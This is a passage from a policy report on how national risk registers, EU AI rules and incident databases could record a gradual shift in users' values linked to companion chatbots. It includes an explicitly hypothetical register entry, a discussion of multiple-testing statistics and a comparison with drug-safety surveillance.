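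None of the three most relevant chapters mentions a change in values. The chapter on AI covers job losses, biased outputs, criminal misuse, disinformation, privacy and energy use. The chapter on digital platforms links heavy social media use to depression, anxiety and isolation, and raises the possibility of weaker social cohesion. The chapter on disinformation discusses polarization and the loss of trust in institutions. A fall in tolerance arguably belongs under social cohesion, but the analysis gives no indicator that would reveal it.

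The disinformation chapter provides a precedent for using survey data. It reports that the share of UK citizens who trust the news fell from 51% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Trust in news is an attitude rather than a value, and the chapter doesn't estimate how far trust would have fallen without social media or AI. Still, officials evidently accept that a slow change in survey answers can be evidence of a national risk.

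Officials could list a risk before finishing their analysis of it. End-to-end encryption is among the 26 risks listed, with a note that its analysis is still under review. Keeping an entry current would be harder, because the government describes the document as a snapshot and has promised a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which can last until 2029. Monitoring a drift requires the same indicators in every edition, and preferably a table of new readings between editions.

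Chronic risks can also influence the National Risk Register, which lists emergencies. Whenever the government updates it, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks interact with that risk. They might explain, for example, how falling tolerance could make riots after a terrorist attack more likely. The 2026 edition also has a new entry on interference in democratic processes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* quotes the entry's list of possible causes, which includes "deterioration of the online information space". The entry comes closer to describing gradual change than most acute risks do, but it covers interference with democracy rather than changes in what citizens value.

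Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the UK's science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which covers risks to society as well as to security and the economy. This register is a third option, and probably the best place in the UK for an early entry about values, because it is specific to AI and isn't limited to emergencies.

### Manipulation, autonomy and civic discourse in other lists

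*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes an MIT database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks and sorted by cause and by the area of life they affect. The causal categories fit the companion-chatbot example fairly well, because an AI system would cause the effect, which would be unintentional and occur after deployment.

The categories for effects are less helpful because none is named for changing values. The nearest is "overreliance and unsafe use", where the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* warns that relying on AI can compromise autonomy and weaken social ties. MIT CSAIL's list also includes influence at scale, targeted manipulation, and the loss of human agency and autonomy. A person can adopt new priorities without depending on a chatbot or losing the ability to choose, so someone who searched only these categories could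 miss the problem. The same limitation applies to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which, according to IISD, lists risks to human autonomy among its systemic risks.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models meet their legal duties. It lists four risks that every signatory must examine, including "harmful manipulation", which it defines as the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The definition gives special attention to long exchanges and to influence that people can't detect, both of which are relevant to chatbots. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest intent, so a companion chatbot that makes people less tolerant merely by always agreeing with them may not qualify. Signatories are still discussing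 how to apply the category. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a taskforce meeting that covered how to identify scenarios for it.

Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to public mental health, democratic processes and society as a whole. Value drift has some features the code associates with systemic risk: it may grow with the number of users, compound over time and be hard to reverse. It doesn't develop quickly, but the code doesn't require that. The code does require the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Value drift may not meet this condition, because a much weaker model can also agree with everything its user says.

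The code also applies to model developers, while other companies build many companion apps on those models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code, includes a statement in which the experts who led the drafting assume that only about 5 to 15 companies will have these duties.

The AI Act separately bans some manipulative techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate, but that the threshold for breaking it is high. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, refers to techniques that impair a person's autonomy and may distort behavior "in a significantly harmful manner". It would be very hard to argue that a 0.08 SD fall in average tolerance meets that description.

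The Digital Services Act leaves more room for gradual, unintended effects than the code's definition of manipulation does. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks described earlier, such as harm to civic discourse, at least once a year and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. A platform could report that its recommendations had made users less willing to hear opposing views, since that would damage civic discourse. It would have less reason to report that they had made users care more about ambition and less about tradition.

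The EU rules all have each company assess its own products, so a change common to several companies' products may be nobody's responsibility. If competing chatbots all moved people's values the same way, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, each company could truthfully report that switching to a rival would make little difference.

### A sample register entry

The entry below is hypothetical, including every number. It concerns an invented country with 40 million adults.

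| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Risk statement | Regular use of companion chatbots could make adults less tolerant of people unlike themselves than they would otherwise be |
| Pathway | Chatbots rarely disagree with users, who may lose patience with people who do. Nobody has tested this |
| Population | 4 million adults who use a companion chatbot at least weekly |
| Indicators | Users' average tolerance score, the SD of their scores, and the share with very low scores |
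| Baseline | The change among similar non-users, adjusted for differences in trend before users started |
| Latest reading | End of 2031: average 0.08 SD below the baseline (plausible range 0.01 to 0.15, after allowing for three indicators). No detectable change in the other two |
| Possible consequences | More conflict at work and between neighbors. No evidence yet |
| Trigger for investigation | The plausible range for any indicator excludes zero, in either direction. **Met** |
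| Trigger for escalation | The average is at least 0.10 SD from the baseline, in either direction, in two rounds running. **Not met** |
| Causal confidence | Low |
| Likelihood | 20–50% that the average will be at least 0.10 SD below the baseline in 2036 (expert judgment) |
| Response | Fund a randomized trial of a companion chatbot that disagrees more often. Repeat the survey |
| Owner | A named official in the technology ministry. The national statistics office supplies the readings |
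| Review date | 30 June 2034, after the next survey round |
| Closing rule | Close the entry if two rounds running rule out a shift of 0.10 SD or more |

The entry covers users, not the whole public, because the national average would fall by only 0.008 SD.

Users shifted more than similar non-users, but no experiment has shown a lasting effect, so causal confidence is low on the scale from the previous section. The trial could raise or lower that rating. It would also test the suspected pathway, which the survey cannot do.

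An entry without an owner tends to stay unchanged until somebody deletes it. In the UK, one candidate for owner is the Societal Resilience Team at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the team monitors how people and organizations use advanced AI and gives the government risk assessments. The owner shouldn't also produce the measurements, since an official who had promised to solve a problem would have an interest in the next survey showing that it was gone.

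The entry stays open until the evidence is good enough to rule out a shift that matters, so a finding of "no detectable change" is not enough to close it.

### Twenty indicators and a 64% chance of a false alarm

A register covering many values would face the same problem as the study with 38 tests described earlier. Suppose officials track 20 independent indicators and investigate whenever one differs from its baseline at the usual 5% significance level. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

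Real indicators aren't independent. People who value obedience often value tradition too, so an unlucky sample can set off false alarms on both indicators. This overlap makes it somewhat less likely that a given round produces any false alarms, but those that occur tend to come in groups, which makes them look more convincing.

Officials can reduce false alarms in several ways, but each has a drawback. The table assumes 20 independent indicators, two samples of 1,200 people and the design effect used earlier.

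| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Smallest change the survey would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 20 indicators, each tested at 5% | 64% | 0.14 SD |
| Any of 20 indicators, each tested at 0.25% | 5% | 0.19 SD |
| Any of 3 main indicators, each tested at 1.67% | 5% | 0.16 SD |
| Any of 20 indicators at 5%, in two rounds running | 17% | 0.16 SD, but one round later |

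The second rule, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk equally among the 20 tests, so each value is tested at the 0.25% level. Officials are then less likely to be embarrassed by a false alarm but more likely to miss a real change. Suppose two of the 20 values really have shifted, by 0.14 SD each. If officials tested each value at the 5% level, they should expect 1.6 true alarms and 0.9 false ones, so more than a third of their alarms would be false. At the 0.25% level, false alarms almost disappear, but officials would miss more than half of the real shifts.

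As a compromise, officials can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the 20 results from strongest to weakest and compares the strongest with a 0.25% threshold, the second with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. They then find the weakest result that meets its threshold and raise an alarm for it and every stronger result. If the indicators are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms at 5% or less.

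Waiting for a second round gives only limited protection against false alarms, because officials would usually compare both rounds with the same starting survey. If that survey happened to overestimate tolerance, every later round would seem to show a fall. The table therefore gives a 17% chance of a false alarm in the same direction twice across the 20 indicators, compared with about 2.5% if the two readings were independent.

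The sample entry uses three main indicators chosen in advance and requires two survey rounds only for escalation. The first alarm leads to another survey and a trial, which cost little compared with regulating an industry, so a government can tolerate more false alarms at that stage. Other indicators can stay on a published watch list, where a surprising reading is followed up in the next round instead of becoming a new entry.

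### A database record with no victim or date

Some register entries don't belong in an incident database. The fall in obedience from the previous section is one, since most of it had little to do with direct chatbot use and many people would welcome it. The companion-chatbot finding is a better candidate. Here is a hypothetical record of it beside the details editors usually have.

| Field | Typical single case | Hypothetical aggregate record |
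|---|---|---|
| Title | Chatbot allegedly contributed to a teenager's death | Companion chatbots allegedly contributed to lower tolerance among regular users |
| Who | A victim | **Exposed population:** 4 million adults who used one at least weekly |
| When | A date | **Period:** January 2029 to December 2031 |
| Harm | Death or injury | Average tolerance 0.08 SD below the baseline (plausible range 0.01 to 0.15). Number of people affected unknown. People disagree about whether this is a harm |
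| System | One product | Four companion apps, which the survey cannot separate |
| Evidence | Lawsuit and press coverage | Panel survey with a registered plan |
| Causal claim | The family's allegation | Low confidence |
| **Linked cases** | Other incidents involving the product | Three incidents in which relatives allege that a chatbot encouraged a user to cut off people who disagreed with them. The estimate does not depend on them |
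| Related record | None | The national register entry |

Editors should avoid calculating a number of victims. An average fall of 0.08 SD could mean that all 4 million users changed by that amount, or that 400,000 changed by 0.8 SD and the others not at all. The second possibility would be much more worrying for the people involved, but the average is the same in both cases. Comparing the full distributions might distinguish them if the survey were large enough.

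The linked cases need a warning for the opposite reason. They make an abstract finding easier to understand, and a reader may remember the man who stopped speaking to his sister long after forgetting the 0.08. But three cases among 4 million users are almost no evidence of how common the problem is.

The EU code already allows for some of these fields. A signatory reporting a serious incident can give approximate start and end dates if the exact ones are unclear, and can describe an "affected group" instead of a victim. The report must also include relevant patterns from the signatory's monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. But the code's deadlines are still built around sudden events and fit poorly with a drift that took three years to detect. A signatory has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, counted from when it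 learns that its model was involved.

A new survey round should update the existing record and keep the old reading visible, because opening a new record each time would make one drift in values look like several incidents. A register that used MIT's risk taxonomy, as the AI Incident Database already does, could link each risk to the cases filed under it. The database would also need a new category for measured harm to a group, since its "issue" label fits the aggregate record badly.

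### Learning from drug safety

Drug regulators have combined single cases with population figures for decades. In the United States, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects through MedWatch, which Wei and Heim describe as one main system with different forms for different kinds of reporter. A report that someone fell ill after taking a drug doesn't establish that the drug was responsible or how often the problem occurs, so regulators use reports to decide what to investigate.

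Vaccines have a similar reporting system, and an episode from 1999 shows how the two kinds of evidence can be used together. By July of that year, US health officials had received 15 reports of infants who developed a dangerous bowel obstruction after getting a new rotavirus vaccine. They advised doctors to stop using it while researchers investigated. The researchers compared infants who had suffered the obstruction with similar infants who had not, and found that those with the obstruction were more likely to have been vaccinated. They estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew it that October.

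Neither kind of evidence would have been enough on its own. Some infants develop this obstruction without being vaccinated, so the 15 reports could have been a coincidence. But without the reports, researchers might not have looked for such a rare effect until many more children had fallen ill. For companion chatbots, incident databases already contain something like these reports, but nobody is yet doing the population studies.

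Drug harms usually come to light through individual reports, such as those from parents who notice that their baby is sick. People rarely notice that they have become slightly less tolerant, so they won't report it. For changes in values, surveys would therefore have to provide the first warning, and researchers would then look for individual cases and chat logs that might explain the change.

Exposure to a chatbot is also harder to define than exposure to a vaccine. A vaccine dose has known contents and medical records show who received it, whereas a chatbot can change overnight while keeping its name, and two users of the same version may have completely different conversations. The bowel obstructions were easier to link to the vaccine because they tended to occur within two weeks of a dose, while a change in values could take years. People may also disagree about whether a given change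 in values is bad, whereas everyone agrees that a bowel obstruction is.

Drug regulators can also require trials before a product goes on sale and further studies afterwards. No one has such powers over chatbots' effects on values. The toolkit can only encourage departments to keep good records, and the managers of an incident database can only ask companies to respond.

Wei and Heim also warn about using one system for both learning and enforcement. People report problems more readily when the purpose is to learn than when a report could lead to a fine, so few systems try to do both. A company that shares figures on its users' values for a public record will probably stop if regulators use the first bad reading to punish it. It would be better to keep the shared measurements separate from enforcement and let regulators demand their own evidence when they want to act against a company.

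### Should governments monitor values at all?

The most serious objection is that governments could misuse the results. In the obedience example, a ministry that listed "falling respect for authority" as a national risk could use it to justify propaganda in schools, or pressure on AI companies to make chatbots more deferential to the state. It could also look up which religious or ethnic groups had the "wrong" values. Even a well-meaning official might treat the present majority's values as correct.

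The World Values Survey and the General Social Survey have published figures on people's values for decades, and a government that wants to interfere with people's beliefs can do so without a risk register. But an official label calling a particular change a risk would be new. That label would carry authority, and no safeguard would make it harmless under a government determined to abuse it.

Safeguards can still limit the damage in a democracy. An independent statistics office or university can hold the answers and publish only totals, with no breakdown for small minorities. The thresholds can apply equally to a rise and a fall, as they do in the sample entry. The planned responses can be limited to AI products, so that the register never becomes a list of things to change about citizens. The UK's Chronic Risks Analysis advises people who use it in workshops to "resist allowing one particular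 value set to dominate". An official register of values would need to make that a binding rule and involve opposition parties and civil society groups in choosing the indicators.

Vague entries could also distract officials from urgent risks such as pandemics and power cuts. This is a good reason to reject an entry that reads only "AI may change society's values", which nobody could act on or disprove. It applies less to an entry with a baseline, a trigger and a closing rule, which needs little attention until the trigger is met. On present evidence, value change shouldn't be listed as a 27th chronic risk. A paragraph and one or two indicators in the existing AI chapter would be enough, and officials could list it separately if causal confidence rose to moderate.

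Finally, an entry may imply harm that nobody has shown. Readers of a list of risks reasonably assume that everything on it is bad, and a company named in an incident database may lose customers over an effect that later disappears. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does little to change how a headline reads. It helps more to label the entry clearly, by putting "allegedly" in the title, giving the causal confidence next to it, and recording who considers the change harmful and why.

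Editors could also wait for moderate confidence before naming products in an aggregate record. This is a higher standard than they apply to single cases, where an allegation is enough. The difference is defensible because a company can answer an accusation about a specific conversation but can hardly defend itself against a shift of 0.08 SD spread across four competing apps. The drawback is that users of the worst app would learn about it later. If the survey included enough users of each app to compare them, that delay would be harder to justify, and editors should publish the comparison.
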